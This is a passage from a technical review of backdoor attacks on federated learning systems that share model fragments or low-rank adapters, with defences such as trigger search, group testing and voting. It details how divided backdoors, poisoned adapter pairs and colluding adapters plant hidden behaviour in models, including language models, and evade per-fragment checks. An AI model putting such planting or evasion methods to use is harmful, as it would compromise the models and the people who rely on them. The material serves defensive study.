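*FL-PLAS* turns the private classifier into a full defence for systems with a server. The server averages the feature extractors it receives without trying to identify who is malicious, so the defence doesn't need an honest majority. The researchers tested it with 90 malicious participants out of 100:

| Attack | Ordinary averaging | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger, MNIST | 100% | 10% |
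| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 5% |
| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49% | 1% |
| Green cars labelled as birds, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 0.4% |
| Unusual aircraft labelled as trucks, CIFAR-10 | 84% | 47% |

The last attack uses real photographs of a kind that hardly occurs in anyone's data, so the honest classifiers haven't learned to handle them and rely on whatever features the shared layers supply. This is probably why the defence did worst against this attack, and BapFL exploits the same weakness. *FL-PLAS* mentions attacks that optimise the trigger and others that poison "backdoor-critical layers", the layers on which a backdoor most depends, but its main tests cover neither kind. The defence doesn't need an honest majority against the attacks in the table, but the results don't show whether this holds for the stronger attacks of 2023 and 2024.

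In five common image networks, keeping the classifier private withholds only 0.05% to 0.38% of the parameters. Clean accuracy under attack was one to four percentage points lower than with ordinary averaging and no attackers, and the loss was largest in the test with unusual aircraft.

Keeping more layers local than just the classifier can block more of the attack, but it lowers accuracy. In a MobileNet on CIFAR-10 with 90% malicious participants, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised the attack success rate from 11% to 37% and clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ye and colleagues found a similar change in their 11-layer network, where sharing six layers instead of seven reduced the success of older attacks by more than 40% and accuracy by about 1%. The BapFL attack still succeeded 59% of the time with six shared layers, and sharing fewer reduced accuracy considerably. The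 best number of layers to share depends on the network, and a participant can't find it by measuring attack success without a trigger to test.

In a system without a server, a receiver can make this choice alone by ignoring the values it receives for certain layers. If an honest participant in Qi's ResNet-34 experiment had refused the third and fourth blocks, the attackers could have reached it only through the final layer, where their attack failed. But the participant would then have had to train about 94% of the network using only its own data. Refusing just the final layer would have left it almost nothing to train this way, but the attackers would still have supplied two-thirds of every average in the blocks that feed that layer.

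## Backdoors that need several fragments together

When Qi and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with single fragments, both malicious participants sent the same layers, and those layers contained the whole backdoor. Attackers can also divide a backdoor between them, so that each sends a fragment that does little harm by itself. The honest participant then assembles the backdoor by averaging the fragments it receives.

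### A second condition

An ordinary backdoor activates when the input contains the trigger. If the backdoor is divided, the trigger has no effect until the receiving model has embedded a particular set of fragments.

The traffic-sign classifier shows how this works over several rounds. Its score is s + v · relu(u · t), and it answers "stop" as long as the score is positive. An ordinary stop sign gives s = 3. Suppose a receiver starts with u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. One attacker sends u = 5 every round and another sends v = −1. Nobody else sends these two parameters, and the receiver's own training doesn't change them, so each round of averaging moves them halfway towards the attackers' values. The table gives the score for a stop sign with the trigger on it.

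| Fragments embedded | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u only | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| v only | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |

Together, the two fragments change the answer in the third round, but neither changes it alone, however often the receiver embeds it. The receiver still answers "stop" in the first two rounds, so even someone who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong in those rounds by looking only at the answers.

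*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several attackers plant together, defines the second condition precisely. Its definitions are for pieces of a trigger, but they also fit fragments. Let F be the full set of malicious fragments, and let ASR(S) be the attack success rate after a receiver has embedded only the fragments in S. The definitions use a high threshold τ and a low threshold ε.

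- The fragments show necessary composition if ASR(F) is at least τ and ASR(S) is at most ε for every smaller set S.
- They are independently effective if at least one of them reaches τ alone.
- They show partial composition if ASR(F) is at least τ but neither of the other descriptions applies.

With τ = 90% and ε = 15%, two fragments that score 10% and 12% alone but 95% together show necessary composition. If one of them scored 50% alone, the composition would be partial.

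*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers backdoors that appear when whole language models are merged. It calls a backdoor multi-sided if it needs several models that the attacker has prepared, and one-sided if it needs only one, which becomes dangerous when somebody merges it with honest models. The same fragment can belong to either kind, depending on who receives it. The malicious u is enough to create the backdoor if the receiver already has v = −1, but a receiver with v = 0.5 must also get the malicious v.

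### Splitting the trigger instead of the model

The term "distributed backdoor attack" usually refers to an attack that splits the trigger rather than the model, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *DBA*. If the trigger is a block of pixels, one attacker might train on pictures with the upper half and another on pictures with the lower half. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that each attacker then sends an update that is already poisoned, and the parts of the trigger are combined only in the picture that activates the backdoor in the finished model. *DBA-DFL* (2025) applies the idea to systems without a server, where the attackers in each cluster of the network divide a trigger among themselves and each poisons its own local model.

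A receiver can run the complete model sent by a participant in a split-trigger attack, and that model may already respond to the participant's piece of the trigger. In a divided-backdoor attack, the participant sends an incomplete model, and there may be no bad behaviour to find until the other part arrives.

Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to test how much the pieces of a split trigger depend on one another. Models trained on the separate pieces responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger. In models trained on the complete trigger, a single piece achieved only 19% of that rate. No model required all the pieces, so splitting a trigger produced several partly working backdoors.

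Lian and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence that splitting a trigger makes attacks stronger. Earlier studies compared a single attacker using the whole trigger with several attackers using one piece each, so the number of attackers changed as well. None of the 19 studies in the review compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete one. When the team separated the two effects, adding attackers raised the success rate in all 30 settings, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending largely on where the pieces were. Pieces in the corners of the picture had a higher success rate than the complete trigger on three datasets, while the compact layout from the original attack brought no gain.

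These runs used image patches and ordinary averaging of whole models, so the numbers don't apply to fragments. But any experiment meant to show that a divided backdoor gains from cooperation also has to keep the number of attackers constant and measure what each part does alone.

### The cooperative experiment

Qi and colleagues introduce a divided attack, FTBA*, because their attack was weaker when two attackers had masks covering different parts of the model and prepared their fragments independently. In FTBA*, the attackers know each other's masks and prepare fragments that fit together.

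The experiment again used a ResNet-34 and CIFAR-10. One attacker sent the third block, which holds about 32% of the network's parameters, and the other sent the fourth block and the final layer, which hold about 62%.

| Malicious fragments | Attack success rate in the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| Both, prepared together | Nearly 100% within 20 rounds for BadNet, Trojan and Adaptive_patch; slower for Blend |
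| Both, prepared separately | Similar, but only after 100 rounds or more |
| One attacker's only, from the cooperative version | Below 20% on average for most triggers |

As in the single-fragment experiment, the paper uses "rounds" and "epochs" interchangeably, so the comparison between 20 and 100 is more reliable than either number alone.

The first two rows come close to the comparison missing from the research on split triggers. The same two attackers sent the same layers, so the faster success must come from how they prepared those layers. The attack also succeeded about as quickly as the single-fragment version, although each attacker probably had less weight in the averages. If the honest participants sent the same layers as before, each parameter in the third and fourth blocks had one outside sender instead of two, and the attackers' share of an honest participant's new value fell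 from two-thirds to one-half.

The third row is harder to interpret because removing an attacker both takes away the matching fragment and halves the number of malicious participants. A cleaner test would keep both attackers and have them send the same half of the divided backdoor. The single-fragment experiments came close to this when both attackers poisoned only the fourth block and the final layer. This restriction made the attack less efficient but did not stop it, so those layers can carry a backdoor by themselves. Their weakness in the cooperative experiment may be due to how the attackers prepared them, the loss of one sender, or both.

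### How strict the condition is

Qi and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than the one in their introduction, which says that the backdoor appears "when and only when" the fragments are combined in an honest participant's model. With three triggers, the backdoor appeared quickly when both fragments were present. With Blend it took longer, although cooperation improved its speed and success rate.

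"Only when" is the more doubtful part. With ten classes, even a clean network scores about 10%. An average just below 20% would be nearly twice that, while an average of 11% would be hard to distinguish from no backdoor. An average can also hide one honest participant whose model responds much more strongly than the others', and the figure applies only to most of the triggers, so there may be an exception. Most of the cooperative attacks show necessary composition if ε is 20%, but perhaps none do if it is 12%.

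The middle row of the table also suggests that the effect is gradual, since fragments the attackers prepared separately still combined into a working backdoor, given enough time. The cooperative fragments worked much sooner, which makes them a greater danger to a system that trains for only a few rounds. But even when senders had no opportunity to plan together, a receiver can't assume that their fragments are safe in combination.

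Qi and colleagues also conclude that the cooperative attack is harder to detect, but they ran no detector on the fragments. A low attack success rate measures how the receiver's model behaves after embedding one fragment, not whether the numbers in that fragment look unusual. The experiment therefore does not establish the claim, though it is plausible because a receiver that tests one fragment at a time would see little wrong.

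Cooperation also depends on fixed masks that the attackers know in advance. Assigning masks at random each round would make it harder for them to prepare matching parts. This might slow the attack without stopping it, because a receiver keeps the values it has embedded and could receive the two parts in different rounds. The paper leaves changing networks to future research.

The evidence that an attack can work only when fragments are combined is stronger for components that can also run separately. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three types of model on 12 datasets and found that the attack success rate was no better than random guessing in each model before merging, but could reach nearly 100% afterwards. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes pairs of adapters tested on three language models with a standard set of harmful requests. Each adapter alone left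 the models about as safe as before, but together the adapters made them comply with 80% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the automatic judge, without any trigger in the request.

Both findings suggest that fragments might not be easy to check even if they could run. A receiver could test every component separately, find each one harmless, and still end up with an unsafe model. There are too many combinations of components to test them all in advance, as there are with fragments.

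### Adapter pairs

A low-rank adapter changes the model only through the product of its two matrices, A and B, but many federated systems handle the matrices separately. In FedIT, a framework for tuning language models on instructions, the server receives A and B from each participant, averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and multiplies the two averages.

Systems do this to save bandwidth and memory. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, while their product contains 16.8 million.

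The shortcut has a side effect that is easiest to see if A and B are single numbers, a and b. Suppose that two participants send the following:

| | a | b | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second participant | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After separate averaging | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An adapter here is a pair of numbers whose product is added to a weight in the model. If one participant submits (2, 0) and another submits (0, 2), neither adapter alone changes the weight, and a server that multiplied each pair would get zero both times and accept both. But averaging the two adapters gives (1, 1), which changes the weight by 1.

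With n participants, the general rule is

mean(A) · mean(B) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ AᵢBⱼ

The sum includes every A multiplied by every B. Only the n terms where i equals j multiply matrices from the same participant. With ten participants, 90 of the 100 terms combine one participant's A with another's B, and checking each participant's own product covers none of them.

Averaging over more participants weakens the effect, but checking each submission separately still misses it. Suppose eight others join the two in the table and send zeros. The averages of a and b both fall to 0.2, and their product falls to 0.04. A single attacker who sent (2, 2) would also produce 0.04, but its own product would be 4, which might attract attention. Two attackers who split the pair between them get the same result while their own products stay at zero.

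Honest participants also produce mixed terms, so their presence doesn't indicate an attack. One way to remove the mismatch is to give everyone the same fixed A and let them train only B. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages, so the change to that weight matrix comes entirely from the participants' own products. However, this makes the adapter less flexible and doesn't prevent changes in different layers from working together, as u and v do in the traffic-sign classifier.

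### Poisoned adapters in five language models

In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker can do when a server checks A and B separately but not their product. Most of the team works at Shandong University, and one member, Xiuzhen Cheng, also worked on the 2024 attack on fragments, so this is not independent evidence.

The experiments had ten participants, two of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. They tuned five language models on a public collection of 15,000 instructions and answers. The malicious participants did not coordinate, so each sent a complete pair of matrices. Each matrix resembled an honest one, but the product of the pair pushed the model towards bad answers.

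The table compares models from normal training with models from training under attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a higher value usually means less fluent writing. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, with 1 as the maximum. The last column gives the share of answers that the team classed as openly malicious.

| Model | Perplexity | BLEU | Malicious answers |
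|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 14.9 → 30.4 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 18.0 → 38.0 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 3.1% → 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0% → 0.7% |

Perplexity rose sharply in four of the five models, so the attack clearly damaged the text. Its other effects were smaller and less consistent. BLEU fell in three models, stayed the same in one and rose in another. Malicious answers became more common in every model but never exceeded 7%. The 833% increase in factual errors that the paper reports was a rise from 0.8% to 7.6% in LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering.

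Some of the claims also conflict with the measurements. Dong and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack lowered LLaMA-13B's BLEU score from 0.83 to 0.71, which matches the 14.5% drop in the abstract, but their results table shows the score rising from 0.77 to 0.83. They also report that answers of six to ten words became 63% more common in ChatGLM-6B, but their detailed results show a fall from 4.6% to 2.6%. The direction of the perplexity results is probably sound, but the exact size of the damage is uncertain.

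The paper measures a general decline in quality, which ordinary users might notice. It does not demonstrate a backdoor in the sense of a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. The description of the attack mentions a "trigger set" of inputs, but the paper reports no attack success rate for them. The experiments therefore show that separate averaging lets damaging adapters through, but they don't test how well it would hide a backdoor.

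The equations in the paper also reveal where the attackers' influence comes from. Let α be the share of malicious participants. Multiplying out the two averages gives four products with these weights:

| Product | Weight | With α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A, honest B | (1 − α)² | 64% |
| Honest A, malicious B | α(1 − α) | 16% |
| Malicious A, honest B | α(1 − α) | 16% |
| Malicious A, malicious B | α² | 4% |

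If the server instead averaged each participant's matrix product, the malicious participants' products would have a weight of 20%. Averaging the matrices separately reduces this to 4% but adds a 32% weight for products that combine a malicious matrix with an honest one. The effect of these mixed products depends on the sizes and directions of the matrices, and the server can't assess it by examining only the malicious participants' adapters.

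Dong and colleagues propose checking the product AB as a defence, but they did not test it. They acknowledge that it would reduce some of the efficiency that makes adapters attractive. The extra computation can be small if the server needs to know only how large the product is, because it can calculate the sum of the squared entries from two small matrices, each 16 by 16 for an adapter of rank 16.

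Multiplying each participant's own A and B could expose an attacker who sends both halves of a harmful pair, as in these experiments, but it would miss the pair (2, 0) and (0, 2). To catch that pair, the server has to average the matrices first and then multiply them, which gives the change the model will receive. In a system without a server, each receiver would have to do this itself, because participants with different neighbours get different averages. An honest update can also be large, so the receiver would still need to run its model with the combined change to find out what that change does.

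## Testing fragments in a trial copy

A receiver can't run a fragment by itself, so it makes a trial copy of its own model, embeds the fragments in the copy with the usual averaging rule, and tests the result. If the copy passes, the receiver adopts it as its working model. Otherwise it deletes the copy and keeps the old model. Because the trial copy is complete, the receiver can use tests developed for whole models. The receiver needs memory for a second model, so this method doesn't work on devices that can't hold even one.

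### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

The easiest test to run compares clean accuracy before and after embedding the fragment. It would have missed the backdoor in the handwritten-digit demonstration by Qi and colleagues, where clean accuracy stayed at about 97% while the backdoor spread. Steady accuracy is therefore no evidence against a backdoor, though a drop can still expose a faulty or crudely sabotaged fragment.

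Some recent defences use a similar measurement. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) builds temporary models from the participants' updates and measures their errors on synthetic data, which is close to using a trial copy. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), a server tests each participant's complete model on synthetic data. The simplest version accepts only models with an error below the median, so it would flag about half the participants even if all were honest. Another version groups the models by error and looks for outliers.

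These measurements can expose a malicious model only if it does noticeably worse on the test data. A sabotaged model probably will, but a model with a well-made backdoor will do worse only if the test data happen to contain something like the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, needs no example of the trigger. For each class, the tester searches for one small change that makes the model assign every picture in a clean set to that class. If changing a few pixels makes the model label every sign "pass", while every other class needs a much larger change, that small change may be a trigger.

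A tester can run this search on the trial copy because it contains both the fragment and the layers around it. In the toy traffic-sign classifier, a tester who searched a public model with v = 0 would miss the malicious u = 5. Searching a trial copy with v = −1 would show the trigger changing the answer to "pass".

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on detecting backdoors in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, although it took a lot of computing. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, was fast but much less effective on large models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The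 report considers traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's large language models because the possible inputs are so numerous and the triggers so subtle.

Some newer methods work on language models, at least for short triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several on a four-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven classes. Most of them reliably recovered the one-token trigger "mb", but the paper's own method did far better than the others on the phrase "Tell me seriously". That method's search gets slower as the maximum trigger length of J tokens increases, because part of the computation is proportional to 2 + 3 + … + J, which is 5 when J is 3 and 54 when J is 10.

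The results for images look better. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DeBackdoor, a method that needs only a model's answers and less than 1% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, that is fewer than 500 pictures, which many receivers would have. The survey describes its detection accuracy as near-perfect across several architectures, datasets and attacks. However, DeBackdoor searches a predefined range of triggers, such as patches and blended patterns, and may miss other kinds. The survey also mentions attacks designed to evade trigger reconstruction. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, PFedBA, the attack that fits its trigger to the network, often survived an older reconstruction tool.

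Weaknesses in how backdoor defences are tested are another reason to be cautious about near-perfect results. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10. Few tested an attacker who knew about the defence, and hardly any reported running time or memory use. In more than 3,000 further experiments, the review found that the same defence could perform very differently depending on the set-up. A receiver on a small device therefore can't tell from most of these papers whether it has the time and memory to run the test, or whether the test would work on its own model.

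False alarms are another difficulty. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) observes that most detection schemes err on the side of raising an alarm, because missing a backdoor is worse than suspecting a clean class. It also found that some classic reconstruction methods do poorly on triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a faint wave pattern. Reese and colleagues add that models often develop weaknesses much like backdoors without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data. If a receiver tests every round with a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds. With each false alarm, the receiver loses a round of honest contributions.

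### Comparing the model before and after embedding

A receiver also has the version of the model from before the fragments arrived, unlike somebody inspecting a downloaded model. But it can learn little about a backdoor by comparing the two versions' predictions on clean data. In the toy classifier, both versions give an ordinary stop sign a score of 3. In a real network, honest fragments change predictions too, so a difference doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor.

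It may be more useful to run a trigger search on both versions. If a small change to the input causes errors in both, the weakness existed before this round, whereas errors in only the trial copy mean that embedding the fragments introduced it. This could separate many naturally occurring weaknesses from new backdoors, although that is an inference rather than a measured result. A backdoor that builds up over many rounds might change too little in any one round for this comparison to detect, so the receiver should also keep a much older version to test against.

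A receiver can also continue the comparison after adopting the trial copy, when real inputs may contain the trigger. CleanGen compares a language model with a clean reference model and looks for tokens that the first model favours too strongly. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested CleanGen against its own monitor, which also watches the generated text. CleanGen was slightly better at detecting some attacks, but it has to run a second model. The SpecGuard monitor did about as well without one. A receiver could use its old model as CleanGen's reference, but only if the old model is clean. This kind of monitoring can't clear a fragment in advance, because it has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger.

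*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares weights instead of predictions, checking how fine-tuning changed a model's weights against the changes in clean models. The method detected every backdoor in the paper, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. With the weight changes rescaled, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Federated participants may use different learning rates, so a receiver would need the rescaled version. The receiver would also need clean models for comparison, which are hard to obtain when its own model changes every round.

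### Letting other participants vote

One receiver's data may not reveal a problem that other participants' data would. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has several participants test each new model in a system with a server. Each round, the server sends the new joint model and 21 earlier ones to ten randomly chosen participants. Each participant calculates how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones. In the main tests, the server discarded the new model if at least five participants voted to reject it.

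The attack on CIFAR-10 made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voters had such pictures, but the attack changed the model's error rates on ordinary pictures enough for them to detect it. With the settings above, the voters caught every attack. The table gives the share of clean models that the system wrongly rejected.

| Share of all data held by the server | Voters only | Server only | Voters and server |
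|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 13.6% | 2.9% |

The server alone also caught every attack but raised about five to seven times as many false alarms as the voters alone did. When an attacker adapted its update to avoid detection, the server alone missed a third of the attacks on two of the three data splits, while the voters and server together missed none.

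Detection depended heavily on how many earlier models the system used for comparison. With about half the original number, the system missed every attack on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST. With about 50% more than the original number, the voters missed 60% of the CIFAR-10 attacks in one configuration.

Voting fits fragment exchange poorly. Without a server, each receiver has a different model, so the others would have to download its whole trial copy to vote on it. That would undo much of the bandwidth savings and expose the complete model. Even in the original system, the earlier models came to about 200 MB for each selected participant, or perhaps 20 MB after compression. Qi and colleagues also assume that honest participants can't exchange findings. Under that assumption, a receiver would have to judge its trial copy alone, like the server working without votes, which had a higher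 rate of false alarms.

The defence may also start too late to catch a fragment attack. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Andreina and colleagues started from a model that had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds, because honest updates change the error rates sharply early in training. In a second test they switched the defence on after about 500 rounds, and it still caught nearly every attack. But most of the fragment attacks on the ResNet-34 approached full success within about 20 epochs, when a receiver might not yet have 21 stable models to compare. Andreina and colleagues also designed the voting rule for triggers that occur naturally in pictures. They expect other rules could detect other kinds of backdoor, but did not test any.

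Voters can also lie, and if half of the honest voters misjudge a model, the system can tolerate at most three malicious voters out of ten. In *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (2025), participants also test one another's models, and the system limits the effect of false scores by relying on each participant's record over many rounds. Neither approach suits a network that conceals who sent which fragment.

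### How many combinations to test

Qi and colleagues argue that a receiver would have to test combinations of fragments, and that the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of fragments. A receiver can include or leave out each fragment, so n fragments form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets.

| Fragments received | Pairs | Triples | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 511 |
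| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At one second per test, the 511 sets would take under nine minutes, and the triples from 100 fragments would take 45 hours. No computer could test all the sets that 100 fragments can form. Testing more sets also produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag about 26 of the 511 sets even if no fragment contained a backdoor.

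A receiver uses only one combination of fragments in each round, usually all those that have arrived, and it can test that combination directly. It therefore needs one test per round, plus a search if the test raises an alarm. An inspector who wants to certify the fragments for any selection a receiver might make needs exponentially many tests.

If the test is reliable and adding fragments never hides a backdoor, the search can be short. The receiver leaves out one fragment, tests again, and puts the fragment back only if the alarm stops. After the receiver has tried each fragment once, every fragment still in the set is necessary for the alarm. With nine fragments, this takes nine tests after the first alarm. The method would also find both halves of a backdoor that two attackers had divided between them.

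The remaining fragments might contain a second backdoor, so the receiver should remove the set it has found and test the others again. Nine fragments never require more than 54 tests, even if the receiver repeats the whole search several times. This limit was calculated by counting, not measured in an experiment, but it shows that the number of combinations alone does not make testing impractical.

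The search doesn't prove who is malicious. If a malicious participant sends u = 5 and an honest one happens to send v = −1, the receiver will find that removing either fragment stops the backdoor, so it can't tell from the test which sender is to blame.

### How averaging can hide a backdoor

The second condition fails under ordinary averaging. Suppose a receiver has v = −1 and its own u is 0. The table shows the results for a stop sign with the trigger on it, which gets a score of 3 minus the new u.

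| Values received for u | New u | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | stop |
| 5 and 5 | 3.33 | −0.33 | pass |
| 5, 5 and 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | stop |

Either malicious value alone leaves the answer unchanged, but the two together flip it. Adding an honest value of 0 then lowers the average enough to restore the right answer, so a receiver that tests all three fragments together would have no reason to start a search.

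In this example the receiver can safely use the three fragments for now. But its own u is now 2.5, and if training doesn't change that value and the same fragments arrive next round, the average becomes (2.5 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 3.125. The score falls to −0.125 and the sign reads "pass". A clean result holds only for the model and fragments tested, so the receiver has to test again every round. With ten participants and 20 rounds, a serverless system needs 200 tests, compared with 20 for a server that checks one joint model.

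Leaving out a fragment can also create a backdoor. If the honest 0 arrives too late, or the receiver discards it after a false alarm, the other two fragments produce the backdoor. The receiver should therefore decide which fragments to use before running the final test.

Two changes to the procedure would help in the toy model. The receiver could check the score as well as the answer, since a drop from 3 to 0.5 is a warning even though the answer is still "stop". It could also replace each omitted fragment with its own values, so that every average has the same number of terms. The two malicious values would then give 2.5 whether or not the honest fragment was present. This works here because the honest value equals the receiver's own. An honest value below the receiver's own would still lower the average, and in a real network, changes in one layer can cancel changes in another.

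### Testing several participants at once

Group testing is a way to find a few faulty items among many without testing each one. Laboratories can use it to find infected people by pooling samples, because one negative result clears everybody in the pool. If exactly one of 100 fragments is faulty and every group containing it fails, repeatedly halving the set of suspect fragments finds it in at most seven tests.

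*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to federated learning with a server. Secure aggregation hides the individual models, but the server can see each group's combined model. The researchers put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four, so the server needs eight tests instead of 15. The server measures how well each combined model does on 100 validation examples, then uses the pattern of results to work out which participants are probably malicious.

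In one experiment on CIFAR-10, five malicious participants labelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model classified 38% of horses as deer. A single round of group testing reduced this to 5%, although overall accuracy fell from 78% to 77%. The group tests were wrong about 9% of the time on CIFAR-10. On a collection of skin images, where participants had very different data, they were wrong almost 20% of the time, partly because some honest participants' data also harmed the model.

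These results don't carry over easily to hidden triggers. In this experiment, the server could detect the attack using ordinary pictures of horses, and it measured accuracy on the class under attack. If a trigger appeared in no validation picture, those tests would detect little, so the server would have to run a trigger search on each group instead.

Xhemrishi and colleagues also treat a group as contaminated if it has at least one malicious member. This rule fails when a backdoor is divided between two participants, because a group that contains only one of them may test clean. Fifteen participants form 105 pairs, and eight groups of four can include at most 48 of them, so more than half of the possible pairs of attackers would never share a group. Covering every pair with groups of four would take at least 18 tests, more than the 15 needed to test each participant separately. Larger groups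 would cover more pairs, but their honest members would also dilute the malicious values.

*SMTFL* (2025) changes the groups over time. It gives all members of a group the same score, based on how their combined contribution affects the joint model, and removes participants whose total score falls too low. A malicious member may lower the scores of honest members in its group, so the system can put them in different groups in later rounds. Regrouping would also give two halves of a backdoor more chances to be tested together, but the score depends on the model's performance, which a backdoor may leave unchanged.

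### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every search described so far depends on a reliable test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can detect every backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

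One of the proofs covers a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a mechanism based on digital signatures to an existing model. Without the secret key, the tester would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The attack works for any model, but the proof doesn't cover a receiver with a trial copy, who can also read the weights.

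Other proofs cover a tester who sees everything, including the weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. These proofs apply to two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. They don't cover a deep network such as the ResNet-34.

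The proofs also assume that the attacker supplies the complete model. A sender of fragments controls only some of the parameters, and the receiver averages and retrains those values. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training, but averaging with other participants' values changes the parameters differently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an undetectable backdoor can spread through fragments, but it does mean that a receiver can't treat a clean result from any general test as proof that its model is safe.

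*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that if ordinary training can teach a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn the rule in the same way, and needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for a rule that the models could learn, but both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

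Kaneko's result is of limited help to a receiver of fragments, because it concerns reconstructing the rule from examples and a receiver has no examples of the trigger. It also excludes attackers who write values directly into the weights, whereas Qi and colleagues allow malicious participants to change their fragments in any way.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't depend on detection. An outside company could prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. The proof would take a lot of computation, and in federated learning a participant could still train correctly on its own poisoned data. Another remedy is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model. This can disrupt a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but the user needs to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise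 to expect can choose a stronger trigger, and the noise needed to disrupt it may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

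## Why defences that compare parameters weaken when only fragments are shared

A receiver can also look for malicious fragments without running any model, by comparing the values that different participants send. If nine participants report about 0.3 for a parameter and the tenth reports 40, the tenth value is suspicious whatever the parameter does. Many older defences in federated learning work this way, but they need several participants to report the same parameters, which happens less often when participants exchange only fragments.

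### How the comparisons work

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks for the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Suppose that n participants send complete updates u₁ to uₙ and that at most f of them are malicious. Each update gets a score:

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and the server keeps the update with the lowest score. The distance ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences at each position. With ten participants and f = 2 attackers, each score covers the six nearest neighbours. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, which is seven for two attackers. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

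Other defences group updates by similarity and discard those that fall outside the main group. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The median and the trimmed mean combine the reported values for each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean discards the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. Both need honest participants to outnumber malicious ones among those reporting each parameter, not just in the system as a whole.

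Norm clipping limits the size of each update. If the length ‖u‖ of an update u exceeds the limit c, the server multiplies u by c/‖u‖. It often then adds random noise to weaken whatever remains of an attack. A single limit makes sense only if all participants send the same kind of update, even though clipping doesn't compare them directly.

### Fragments with little in common

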